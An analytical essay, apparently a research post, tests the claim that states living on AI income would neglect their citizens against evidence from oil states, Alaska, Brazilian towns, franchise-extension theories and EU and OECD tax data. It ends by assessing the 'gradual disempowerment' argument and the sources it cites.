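2. AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, who will then bring in little or nothing.
3. The income from AI will go to a few AI companies, their suppliers and the states where they operate.
4. States that live on a natural resource tend to neglect their people, and states that live on AI will have the same incentives in a stronger form.
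5. AI will allow governments to detect and defeat nearly every serious revolt.

They conclude that most people will be unable to support themselves or make effective demands unless strong democratic institutions control the income or the economy still depends on human work.

If governments look after people only when people are useful or dangerous, and AI makes people neither, governments will have no reason to look after them. Oil states aren't needed for that logic, but they matter as evidence that governments do behave this way. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely a state living on AI would resemble one living on oil.

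Most oil states own their oil industry or take nearly all of its profits. AI income goes first to private companies, and the state gets what it can tax. This looks more like the oil industry before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of a curse. But representation was still at risk under private control, as it was in Kuwait when the council took an interest in British concessions. Beblawi expected that if a few people controlled a country's rents, either they would use them to seize political power or the political elite would take the rents for itself. Drago and Laine's warning about governments applies most directly if the elite takes the rents.

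The money would often come from a different source too. A small country whose data centres served customers abroad could meet Beblawi's conditions, but an American AI company selling to American businesses earns an internal rent. Beblawi treated internal rent differently because he thought a country could not live on it without a productive sector at home. An automated economy would still have that sector, but it might employ few people. Drago and Laine imagine companies trading energy, computing power and robots with one another, so that much of the economy has no human customers. If that happened, the need for a productive sector would no longer protect citizens from being ignored. So the argument depends on how complete automation becomes, which we can't learn from oil states.

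Oil states need labour for almost everything except producing oil, including building roads, treating the sick and guarding palaces. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, migrants do most of this work. Gulf governments therefore depend rather little on their own citizens' labour outside the state and the security forces, yet they continue to support them. Citizenship has done more for these citizens than being needed has done for the migrants, who have no vote. Under the sponsorship system that Beblawi describes, foreigners could practise many trades only under a citizen's name, and gave that citizen a share of their earnings. Later reforms loosened some of the rules, but migrants are still in a poor position to bargain because the state can deport them.

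Finally, most Gulf monarchies were autocracies before they had oil, while several of the countries where AI companies operate are democracies. Drago and Laine accept that this matters, citing research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine give Norway as the best example but doubt that many countries could copy it. Even so, the research on oil mostly explains why dictatorships last, and it gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to become a dictatorship.

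### Welfare without a vote

Drago and Laine write that states with large resource rents often leave nearly everyone in poverty. Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo gives this claim little support. They cite the country's 24 trillion dollars' worth of untapped minerals, but minerals don't fund a government until they are mined, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, attributes the country's poverty to conflict and instability.

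Several Gulf monarchies have done the opposite of neglecting their citizens, and Drago and Laine quote the evidence themselves. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource rents of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014. The same autocrats had ruled both countries since the 1970s. The figures are deaths of young children per thousand births:

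| | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Oman had been exporting oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea produced it on a large scale only from the mid-1990s, so its government had much less time to spend the money. Still, by 2010 the government had received large revenues for well over a decade, and most of the country's people remained extremely poor.

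Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. They expect an oil-rich ruler to keep the money for himself and a small circle unless he has reason to fear a popular revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a Marxist-led rebellion in the south. He expanded public services while British and Iranian forces helped him defeat the rebels. In 2011, when protests broke out in the port of Sohar and elsewhere, he promised 50,000 new government jobs and a payment for job seekers.

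Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the effects of AI. They argue that a ruler who gives way to a threat can return to repression later, but Oman's welfare state has lasted half a century. Their stronger objection is that AI could remove the threat. For example, if a revolt would cost a ruler 100, and his police could prevent 40 per cent of the damage at a cost of 10, he would spend up to 70 on welfare to avoid the revolt. If automated police could prevent 95 per cent of the damage at a cost of 2, he would spend no more than 7, even if his subjects were just as angry.

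The oil states therefore offer little support for the claim that governments will let their people starve once they no longer need their taxes. Beblawi's theory predicted generous spending, and this was right for much of the Gulf. Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia better support a warning about having no political voice, because their citizens can receive good schools and hospitals without any power to choose who runs the country, or to object effectively if the ruler changes his mind about providing them.

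Saudi Arabia is now a test of the theory in the other direction. It introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in 2018. After oil prices collapsed in 2020, it tripled the rate and stopped paying state employees a cost-of-living allowance. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, cited by the Belfer Center (2026), already describes the Gulf economies as "post-rentier". If taxes bring representation, Saudis should eventually gain some, but they still do not elect a national legislature.

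## Does an established democracy stop listening when its income no longer comes from voters?

Unlike Saudi Arabia, Alaska already had an elected legislature when its oil money arrived. It abolished its state income tax in 1980, three years after its huge northern oil field began producing. For decades afterwards, oil supplied most of the money its legislature was free to spend. Theories of how people won a voice in government don't directly predict what happens when people already have that voice and one of the reasons for granting it has gone.

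Elections may sustain themselves. Parties that want office have to please voters no matter who funds the government, so a vote could still matter even if the voter pays no tax. Or elections may last only while somebody can punish a government for ignoring or cancelling them. Both views fit ordinary years equally well, but they differ over what happens when a government is unwilling to leave office.

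### When does a losing party step down?

Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that democracy lasts when the losers of an election expect to do better by waiting for the next one than by rebelling. In a simplified version, a term in office is worth W to a party, and a governing party that has just lost has a chance q of winning next time. If it refuses to leave, it succeeds with probability x, and strikes, sanctions and the risk of prison cost it C. It steps down if xW − C is less than qW, which is the same as

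x < q + C/W.

With W at 100, q at 0.5 and C at 30, the party would refuse to leave office only if it were more than 80 per cent sure of success. If a windfall raises W to 300, that threshold falls to 60 per cent. More money in the treasury makes cheating more tempting, even if voters are as determined as before. But a party with a good chance of returning to office has a reason to leave peacefully, whoever pays the taxes.

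The people who impose the cost C don't have to be taxpayers. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared an official named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of Germans went on strike, the city lost its water, power and trains, and senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days. German workers already had the vote, and their strike helped save the elected government because Berlin couldn't function without their work.

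An oil windfall raises W but barely changes the rest of the formula, because the state still needs workers, clerks and soldiers. AI could also lower C, by keeping power stations running during a strike, and automated police could raise x. So AI might be harder for a democracy to survive than oil money.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway's governments have answered to parliament since 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913, more than fifty years before anyone found oil there. The political scientist Terry Karl, whose work Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) discuss in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, credits Norway's existing institutions with settling disputes through established routines, correcting mistakes and limiting the scramble for oil money. The country was also already rich enough that its government felt no strong need for new income. Norway now saves most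 of its oil revenue in a fund, and a 2001 guideline lets governments spend only the fund's expected return, which they currently put at 3 per cent a year.

Norway is often the first example people give of a democracy that oil didn't harm, but its government never stopped taxing its people. It charges 25 per cent value-added tax and taxes wages heavily, while its oil fund covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget. Bargaining theorists would therefore expect it to keep listening to voters.

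Alaska is a closer test, because it has no statewide income or sales tax. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than four-fifths said no. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016. Two years later Walker, by then unpopular for this and other reasons, dropped out of the race for re-election. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and return what Walker had withheld. No politician in the state could ignore the subject, although the legislature never paid everything Dunleavy had promised.

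Alaskans therefore kept a good deal of influence over a government they barely paid for. The oil industry, which did pay for it, also had influence. In 2006 federal agents searched the offices of several state legislators, and courts later convicted some of them of taking bribes from an oil services company that wanted a favourable oil tax. Alaska's legislature also could not have cancelled elections, because federal courts would have stopped it.

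The evidence from other American states is less encouraging. In *Lessons from strange cases* (2008), Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe used 73 years of data and found that states which depended more on natural resources had slower growth and less competitive politics. Texas and Louisiana, their case studies, prevented most of their Black residents from voting for much of that time, so they were hardly established democracies when the oil money arrived. *Deep Determinants of Corruption?*, which uses federal corruption convictions between 1976 and 2012, argues that resource windfalls increase corruption only in states that already have a lot of it. That is close to Karl's explanation of Norway.

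### Oil money in Brazilian towns

Brazil offers better evidence about cause and effect. Its municipalities elect mayors every four years and run most primary schools and many clinics. Since the 1980s, municipalities facing offshore oil fields have received royalties under a formula based on lines drawn from the coast out to sea. The wells are far from land and employ few local people, so researchers can separate the effect of the money from the effects of an oil industry. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2011) reports that municipalities' royalties rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008.

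*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared 31 Brazilian coastal areas with offshore oil to 156 without. For each extra real of oil revenue, local governments reported spending 18 centavos on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport and 10 on health. Yet housing and roads got no better, and average household income didn't rise. Only schools and rubbish collection showed signs of improving. Caselli and Michaels suspect that mayors used much of the missing money to enrich themselves or win re-election. In 2008, the authorities accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest producer, of diverting the equivalent of 140 million dollars. The estimates depend heavily on the two areas with the most oil, but *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery* (Katovich) also found that oil discoveries raised revenue and spending without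 improving public services.

Brazilian municipalities also receive federal transfers, which jump when their population passes certain thresholds. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, using random audits to measure corruption. They estimated the effects of a 10 per cent increase in transfers:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
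|---|---|
| Corruption, broadly defined | +4.7 |
| Severe corruption | +7.3 |
| Challengers with a college degree | −2.7 |
| Incumbent mayor re-elected | +4.0 |

Their explanation is that voters see public services but not the mayor's accounts. A mayor who steals 10 from a budget of 100 cuts services by 10 per cent. With a budget of 200, the same theft cuts them by only 5 per cent, so voters are less likely to conclude that the mayor is incompetent. The chance to steal also attracts candidates with poorer prospects outside politics, so the mayor faces weaker challengers. As this theory predicts, voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds.

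Voters may learn, however. Monteiro and Ferraz found that in 2000, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, but the advantage had disappeared by 2004. They think voters at first took new public jobs as a sign of a capable mayor, then discovered how much money the town was receiving and how little they were getting from it.

Bhavnani and colleagues, however, followed 939 coastal municipalities through the elections from 2000 to 2012 and did not find the effect fading. A one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points in municipalities with weak institutions, and made no clear difference where institutions were strong. They measured institutional strength mainly by how much local tax a municipality had collected in 2000, which they treat as a sign of a capable government.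 A bargaining theorist could reply that people who were already paying local taxes watched the mayor more closely. Councils that oversee schools and other services also seemed to restrain mayors, which suggests that institutions matter in their own right, though the data on these councils begin only after the royalties did.

The source of the money also mattered, since municipalities improved their schools with extra tax revenue but not with extra transfers. Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, found some evidence that this gap was smaller in places with a local radio station. So taxes may have worked partly because people learned from them how much money their government had, which they can also learn from journalists. In a 2004 survey in Campos dos Goytacazes, two-thirds of residents underestimated the town's monthly oil income.

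Even the pattern for transfers doesn't always hold. Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison found that the same transfers improved education in the 1980s. But most of the later evidence suggests that elections continue after a windfall and control politicians less well. Neither Alaska's legislature nor Brazil's mayors could abolish elections, so none of this tests whether a national government would.

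### Can a windfall make democracy safer?

Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help a democracy survive by reducing conflict over redistribution. Suppose a poor majority votes for 40 units of public spending that the rich must pay for, and a coup would cost the rich 20. The rich then gain by backing the coup. If oil pays for 30 of the spending, the rich owe only 10, which is less than the coup would cost them, so they are better off leaving the elected government in place.

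But a successful coup also gives the plotters control of the oil money. If they could keep 15 of it, a coup would be worth 25 to them and tempting again. Dunning expects oil to discourage coups more in countries where private wealth is very unequal, because the rich there have the most to fear from voters, and less where oil dominates the whole economy.

Venezuela is the main example. It kept elected governments from 1959 while the military took power in much of South America. When oil income fell in the 1980s, politics became more violent, with deadly riots in Caracas in 1989 and two attempted coups in 1992. Its later history fits the theory less well, because Hugo Chávez's government weakened the courts and the independent press in the 2000s, when it had enormous oil revenues.

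AI income might not have the same calming effect, because a government that didn't own the AI would have to tax some of the richest people in the country to spend the proceeds on everyone else. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, suggests they might tolerate this because extra money is worth less to people the richer they are. A society that AI had made much wealthier could therefore find it easier to agree on redistribution. That depends on the owners caring mainly about what they can consume. If they want money for the power it brings, getting richer may not weaken their resistance.

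### Voters who pay little

In July 2024 the British government announced that it would stop paying about 10 million pensioners a winter fuel allowance. Most were retired and couldn't strike, and as a group they received far more from the state than they paid in tax. In June 2025, after a backlash from voters and its own members of parliament, the government restored the payment to most of them. Older people vote in large numbers, and a party that wants to stay in office can care more about their votes than their taxes.

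A defender of bargaining theory could answer that pensioners paid in earlier, and that today's workers defend pensions because they expect to need them. Both are probably true, but they would give much less protection to a generation that had never worked than to the first generation that lost its work to machines.

The vote has protected other net recipients less well. In 1996 the US Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash support for poor families with children, even though most of the parents could vote. There were fewer of these parents than pensioners, they voted less often, and many other Americans thought they should be working. Payments seem to be much safer when other voters think the recipients have earned them.

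Many people also gained the vote while contributing little that they could easily withhold from the government. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893, when few of them paid any direct tax and none served in the army. In Britain, the Women's Tax Resistance League persuaded more than 200 women to withhold taxes until they could vote, but few of the over 8 million women whom Parliament enfranchised in 1918 had ever paid income tax. The minimum age of 30 also makes it harder to explain the vote as a reward for war work, because it excluded most of the young women who had made shells.

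Women and poor men paid duties on everyday goods, and every economy relied on their work, but for centuries neither their taxes nor their work brought them the vote. The better defence of bargaining theory is that it explains the first parliaments, when few people could vote, and that something else later extended the vote.

### Fear of revolt, and rivalry within the elite

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson proposed that ruling elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution and couldn't make believable promises of future payments. Suppose the poor would stay peaceful in return for 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all, but can threaten a revolt in only two of those years. They know the elite will pay only while it fears a revolt, so its promise is worth 20 to them. The vote is worth the full 100 because it lets them tax the elite every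 year.

In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested whether the threat of revolution led governments to widen the vote, using data from European countries between 1820 and 1938. Unrest at home could be a result of arguments about reform, so they measured the threat by revolutionary events in other countries. Governments were more likely to widen the vote after such events. This is good evidence that elites responded to upheaval abroad, but a foreign revolution can spread hope and new ideas as well as fear.

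The people who caused the alarm didn't always get the vote, either. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them in their winter work. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders and left about four men in five without it.

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer an explanation that doesn't depend on revolt. They argue that many members of the elite wanted more voters because this would make politicians behave better. Suppose a town has 100 voters and 100 coins to spend. A candidate can win by promising about 2 coins each to 51 voters, so the average voter gets 1. Drains would also cost 100 coins and would be worth 1.5 coins to everybody, but a candidate who offered them would lose. With 400 voters, the same money gives each member of a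 majority only about half a coin, so the candidate who offers drains wins. Extending the vote therefore raises the original voters' average benefit from 1 coin to 1.5.

Britain's growing spending on sanitation in the nineteenth century fits this account, since cholera killed rich people too. But the two theories are hard to separate. In 1867, for example, a Conservative government competing with the Liberals passed a reform that roughly doubled the electorate, a year after demonstrators tore down the railings of Hyde Park.

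AI would weaken the first mechanism more directly. The elite leaves the vote in place in quiet years partly because taking it away could bring back the threat of revolt. If automated surveillance and police permanently ended that threat, the vote would lose this protection. Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism requires neither ordinary people's taxes nor the threat of revolt, so it could survive the loss of both. But it requires a divided elite whose members need public services. If a small group of owners agreed with one another and could buy their own security, health care and clean water, they would have little reason to want politicians to compete for everyone's votes.

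### Could votes lose their value while elections continue?

Boix explains the spread of the vote in more economic terms. Early factories relied on unskilled, badly paid workers, and the rich feared what those workers would vote for. Twentieth-century industry needed workers with more skills, so wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear. By his count, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men just after the First World War, but only 13 still did in 1940. The governments that replaced the failed democracies needed taxes, workers and soldiers as much as any in history, so a government's need for its people was not enough to preserve a young democracy.

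Rich, long-established democracies have a much better record, and Boix thinks AI is unlikely to destroy them. Growth has usually made them more stable, and elections push politicians to correct changes that hurt most voters, for instance through retraining or new regulation. He also sees dangers. Employers once had reason to support public schools and health care because they needed capable workers, but AI firms that employ few people may not. Those who profit most from AI could also use their money to block redistribution, since parties need money to compete for votes. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012.

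His reassurance comes from economies where most people worked for a living. If AI replaced nearly all labour, a possibility he considers, growth could continue without raising most people's incomes, and past growth would be a poor guide to the stability of democracy.

In *Is Your Vote Losing Value?* (IDS Bulletin), the development scholar Mick Moore describes a decline in the value of votes that doesn't depend on who pays taxes. He distinguishes instrumental voting, which aims to influence what a government does, from expressive voting, which shows who voters are or whom they dislike. He argues that social media encourage expressive voting and make it cheap to mislead people on a large scale. Fewer people now work in the factories, mines and ports where workers used to meet colleagues from different backgrounds and join unions. The share of people in Britain and the United States who used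 no traditional news media rose from 8 per cent in 2013 to 30 per cent by 2024.

Moore's evidence is stronger on how people get information than on whether their votes have less effect on policy, and he accepts that voters' control over governments was always limited. But the trend he describes would make windfalls more harmful. Brazilian mayors seem to have gained most from oil money and transfers when voters knew little about these funds, and a government that depends on payments from a few AI companies might be just as hard for voters to follow. Moore expects that democracies and autocracies may become hard to tell apart, because both will hold contested elections in which voters are too confused and divided to have much influence.

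## How much of a modern state's income comes from people's work, and what would AI change?

No rich country is close to living on payments from a few AI companies. In 2024 more than half of all tax revenue in the European Union still came from taxes on work, which include the social contributions that employers and employees pay towards pensions and health care. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* gives these shares of total tax revenue:

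| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| Consumption | 28.3% | 26.8% |
| Capital, including company profits and property | 19.7% | 21.6% |

These figures probably understate how much governments depend on work. Workers pay consumption taxes out of their wages, and the capital row includes tax on self-employed people's incomes, which are partly pay for their own labour. The mix also varies considerably between countries. Sweden gets 57 per cent of its tax revenue from labour, while Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta each get more than 30 per cent from capital.

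The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, classifies taxes differently. Its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that in the average member country in 2023, social contributions supplied 25.5 per cent of tax revenue, personal income tax 23.7 per cent, taxes on goods and services about 31 per cent and taxes on company profits 11.9 per cent. In the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, personal income tax and social contributions together made up 63.5 per cent of tax revenue. That share includes some tax on dividends and capital gains, so it is an upper estimate of what Americans paid on their work.

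### Taxes that people pay with the government's own money

Some of these payments give the payer no leverage. European statistics count income tax on pensions and benefits as a tax on labour. In 2024, people without jobs, such as pensioners, paid 11.6 per cent of all labour taxes, or about 6 per cent of total tax revenue.

Suppose a government pays a pensioner 1,000 euros a month and takes back 100 in tax. If she withheld the 100, the government could pay her 900. The same is true of the value-added tax she pays when she spends her pension.

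If AI had replaced most jobs and the government gave everyone an income and then taxed it, ordinary people would still appear in the statistics to be paying for much of the state, although the money had come from AI companies. European revenue already depends more on taxing government payments than it used to. In a statistical analysis by the European Commission, social protection spending accounted for 13 per cent of the explained changes in labour tax revenue between 2015 and 2019, and 23 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Part of the increase came from the schemes that protected jobs during the pandemic.

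### Has AI already changed where the money comes from?

Tax figures so far show no sign that AI is moving income from workers to companies. In March 2026 the European Commission reported that revenue from labour taxes had grown by 6.6 per cent in 2024, faster than revenue from consumption taxes (5.0 per cent) or capital taxes (4.1 per cent). The OECD's *Tax revenue context* compares 43 countries and territories, mostly for 2024. Personal income tax revenue rose relative to national income in 33 of them and fell in 6, while corporate tax revenue fell in 22 and rose in 17. If AI were already shifting income on a large scale, one would expect roughly the opposite.

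Capital's share of EU tax revenue rose by about two percentage points over the decade, but it had already reached 21.9 per cent by 2022, before many people had used an AI chatbot. Most of the offsetting fall was in the share from consumption taxes, largely because environmental taxes brought in less.

Governments have also kept turning to wages for more money. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes and contributions took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the most since 2016. This figure is a tax rate, and a higher rate could keep revenue from wages steady for a while even if total wages were falling.

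The latest revenue figures here are for 2024, so they don't reflect any effects of AI since then. In September 2026, the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* still described AI's effects on employment and wages as uncertain.

### What if most income went to capital?

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to the owners of capital. The government taxes labour income at 35 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. Then AI doubles the country's income, and labour's share falls to 20 per cent.

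| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax from labour | 21 | 14 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 32 |
| Total revenue | 29 | 46 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 72% | 30% |

Before the change, a government would have lost nearly three-quarters of its revenue if all its workers had stopped paying taxes. Afterwards, it would still have 32 without collecting anything from workers, more than its total revenue before the change.

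The government might still feel short of money, though, because its revenue has fallen from 29 to 23 per cent of national income and people who have lost their wages will want help. To keep taking 29 per cent, it would have to raise its tax on capital from 20 to 27.5 per cent. It can therefore be independent of workers only if it can tax the owners of capital, who may be well placed to refuse or move.

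The example's fall of 40 percentage points in labour's share would also be far larger than any in recent history. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

### A model of a smaller change

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate what more modest automation would do to European budgets. They model an economy with a private sector and a public sector that provides services such as schools and hospitals. Each sector's work consists of many tasks, and AI increases the number that machines can do. The tax rates come from EU data for 2023, when governments took about 37 per cent of labour income and 19.6 per cent of capital income.

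In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 of every 100 tasks in the private sector and 2.5 of every 100 in the public sector. Automating a task at first saves 20 per cent of its cost. The economy grows by 12 per cent, wages by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent.

The government's deficit nevertheless increases by 0.87 per cent of value added, a measure of output close to GDP. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and because capital is taxed at a lower rate than labour, the government loses 0.174 points of revenue for each point that moves from labour to capital. This accounts for 0.79 points of the 0.87-point increase. Most of the rest arises because schools and hospitals need many workers, so their relative cost rises with wages.

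This result assumes that public services grow by about 11 per cent, as people would want when their incomes rise. If the government kept services as they were, the deficit would shrink by 1.54 per cent of value added. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without changing the deficit. So in this model, AI leaves a government short of money mainly if the government expands services as much as people want.

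The results also depend on how much capital is available and who owns it. These are changes in the deficit, as a percentage of value added:

| | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| The amount of capital can't grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own the added capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own it and pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

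If the amount of capital can't grow, wages fall by 9 or 10 per cent, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. The rows on foreign ownership matter for Europe, which may come to rely on AI systems owned by American firms.

Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They assume that everyone who loses a job finds another, so they probably understate the strain on budgets if AI causes unemployment. But they also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with prices or wages, governments would save more than the 0.87 per cent they lost.

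By their figures, the state would still be far from able to do without its workers. At their tax rates, labour's share of the revenue from labour and capital falls from 67 per cent to 63 per cent with the change. If automation goes twice as far, the share falls to about 59 per cent.

Bargaining theory does not predict that people would lose their voice in such a country. Prichard found that taxpayers in Africa were more likely to gain something when their government badly needed revenue, and this government would need it. But most of the new income would belong to owners of capital, so they would have the most to offer. The warning that governments will stop needing their people applies to a case closer to the earlier illustration, where machines do most of the work.

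### Taxing AI

Some AI companies expect governments to need new revenue. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, quote a proposal by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that governments rely more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and lasting returns from AI.

In Jackson and Kanik's model of an economy where one company controls AI, taxing the company's early profits doesn't raise enough to compensate the workers whose wages AI pushes down. The government also has to tax the engineers and researchers who build AI, whose wages are rising. The state would therefore still need some people's work during the transition, but only that of a small and well-paid group. Later the company's profits grow large enough to cover all the compensation, and the state would no longer need to tax even the engineers and researchers.

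*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a tax on the use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10 per cent token tax, a company that charged a dollar would owe the government ten cents. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies or data centres would also receive money. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts to make it harder for AI companies to under-report them.

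A tax on AI could in principle keep the state dependent on its people by making AI more expensive, so that firms kept more workers. But Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to final consumers. They would exempt AI services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax. The exemption may be sensible economics, but it gives up most of what the tax could do to preserve the need for workers.

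Consumers would gain little leverage from paying a token tax. The tax would be part of the price, as the beer duty was for British labourers, and people who lived on government payments would be paying it with the government's own money. The tax could fund public services, but the state would depend on the companies that collected it.

### Giving people a share

Other proposals would make the public a part-owner of firms that use AI. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public fund that would own shares in firms using AI and robots. Firms that received large research grants, computing power or contracts from the government would give the fund 1 to 5 per cent of their shares. The fund would also get part of a new levy on automation. It would spend its returns on a dividend for every citizen, insurance for displaced workers, education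 and public services.

Nobody has tried this scheme, and the shares alone might not bring in much. If AI firms worth 10 trillion dollars gave up 3 per cent of their shares, the fund would own 300 billion dollars' worth. If it paid out 4 per cent of that a year, it would distribute 12 billion dollars, or 40 dollars each to 300 million people.

A larger fund would have a different problem because, like Goldscheid's plan, it would give the state an income without having to ask taxpayers for it. Syed and colleagues would also use some of the levy to cut payroll taxes, which could keep more people in work but would further reduce what the government gets from each worker. Citizens might defend their dividend at elections, as Alaskans have, but that power comes from their votes, and the fund would not make the government need them.

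Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that if AI could do all essential work, income would go increasingly to the owners of computers and robots. In their view, only policies that spread this income widely would then do much to reduce inequality. They favour either universal basic capital, which would give every citizen a personal stake in the country's productive assets, or a basic income that rises with capital income and is paid for by taxing it.

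Ownership today is very unequal. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

Personal capital comes closest of these proposals to restoring a bargain, because citizens would own something the government wanted to tax. If people could vote their shares, choose directors and move their money, they could put pressure on companies that the government relied on. But if the shares sat in a state-run account that paid a monthly sum, they would be hard to distinguish from a welfare benefit. The government could also tax the companies before they paid dividends, and then it would not need the shareholders' cooperation.

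### Moving the problem to the state

Writers who warn of gradual disempowerment have a more general objection to redistribution. If people lose their wages and the state supports them out of AI income, they no longer depend on employers, but they depend on the state more than ever. Because the state depends less on them, they lose their economic influence over it, and it can now pressure them by threatening to stop paying.

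This is a strong objection to treating payments as a substitute for political power, but a much weaker reason not to make them, because people with no wages and no support would be poor and have even less power. A dividend that the government can only cut for everyone at once is also harder to use as a threat than a benefit that an official can cut off for one critic.

Legal guarantees help only as long as someone can enforce them. After Alaska's governor halved the dividend, a state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money, because the payment depended on yearly budget decisions.

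Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The same reasoning applies to shares and dividends. Citizens are in a better position to demand a permanent claim on AI income while their work still supplies most of the revenue. They would still need a way to hold later governments to the agreement, just as English taxpayers needed one after Magna Carta.

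## What does the gradual disempowerment argument add to these theories?

A law that gives citizens a share of AI income protects them only while governments honour it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last long, because they think two kinds of pressure keep a state serving its people. Voting and public consultations apply explicit pressure. There is also implicit pressure, because a government that needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't let them fare too badly, whether or not anybody votes. They suspect that this implicit pressure matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

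"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how governments depend on taxpayers, on police and soldiers, and on the people who run the legal system. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, overthrow a government that treats them or their communities badly, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Officials and judges decide how strictly to apply a rule, but they would have less discretion if AI systems came to draft laws, interpret them and decide cases. The law might also become so complex that citizens couldn't use it without AI.

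Governments would adopt these systems because rival states were doing so, human administrators cost more, and AI officials would be easier to control. As long as the control worked, AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build a personal following, but they also wouldn't object on grounds of conscience. The early results might be good, with less crime and better public services. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would live well and still vote but have less and less effect on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people would live under rules they couldn't understand, and the state would treat human involvement as a security risk.

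### Do the older works support this?

Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly's 1990 book for the claim that rulers' reliance on their citizens was a key driver of more inclusive and responsive institutions. That fairly describes about half the book, which also tries to explain why the same reliance produced such different governments. The rulers of Russia and Brandenburg depended heavily on their people but gave most of them no say, so the word "inclusive" is too strong.

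*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Levi to argue that even the basic functions of democratic states rest on voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion. Levi's term was "quasi-voluntary", which allows for penalties, but the difference barely weakens the argument.

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan when it describes universal public education as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens. This citation is harder to defend, because Paglayan argues that European and Latin American elites built primary schools mainly because they feared the population and wanted to make its children obedient. In her data on 40 countries between 1828 and 2015, civil wars raised primary enrolment by about 11 percentage points in the long run, from around 20 per cent beforehand. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government focused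 on expanding primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan considered whether the government was trying to appease the rebels or train industrial workers, and rejected both explanations.

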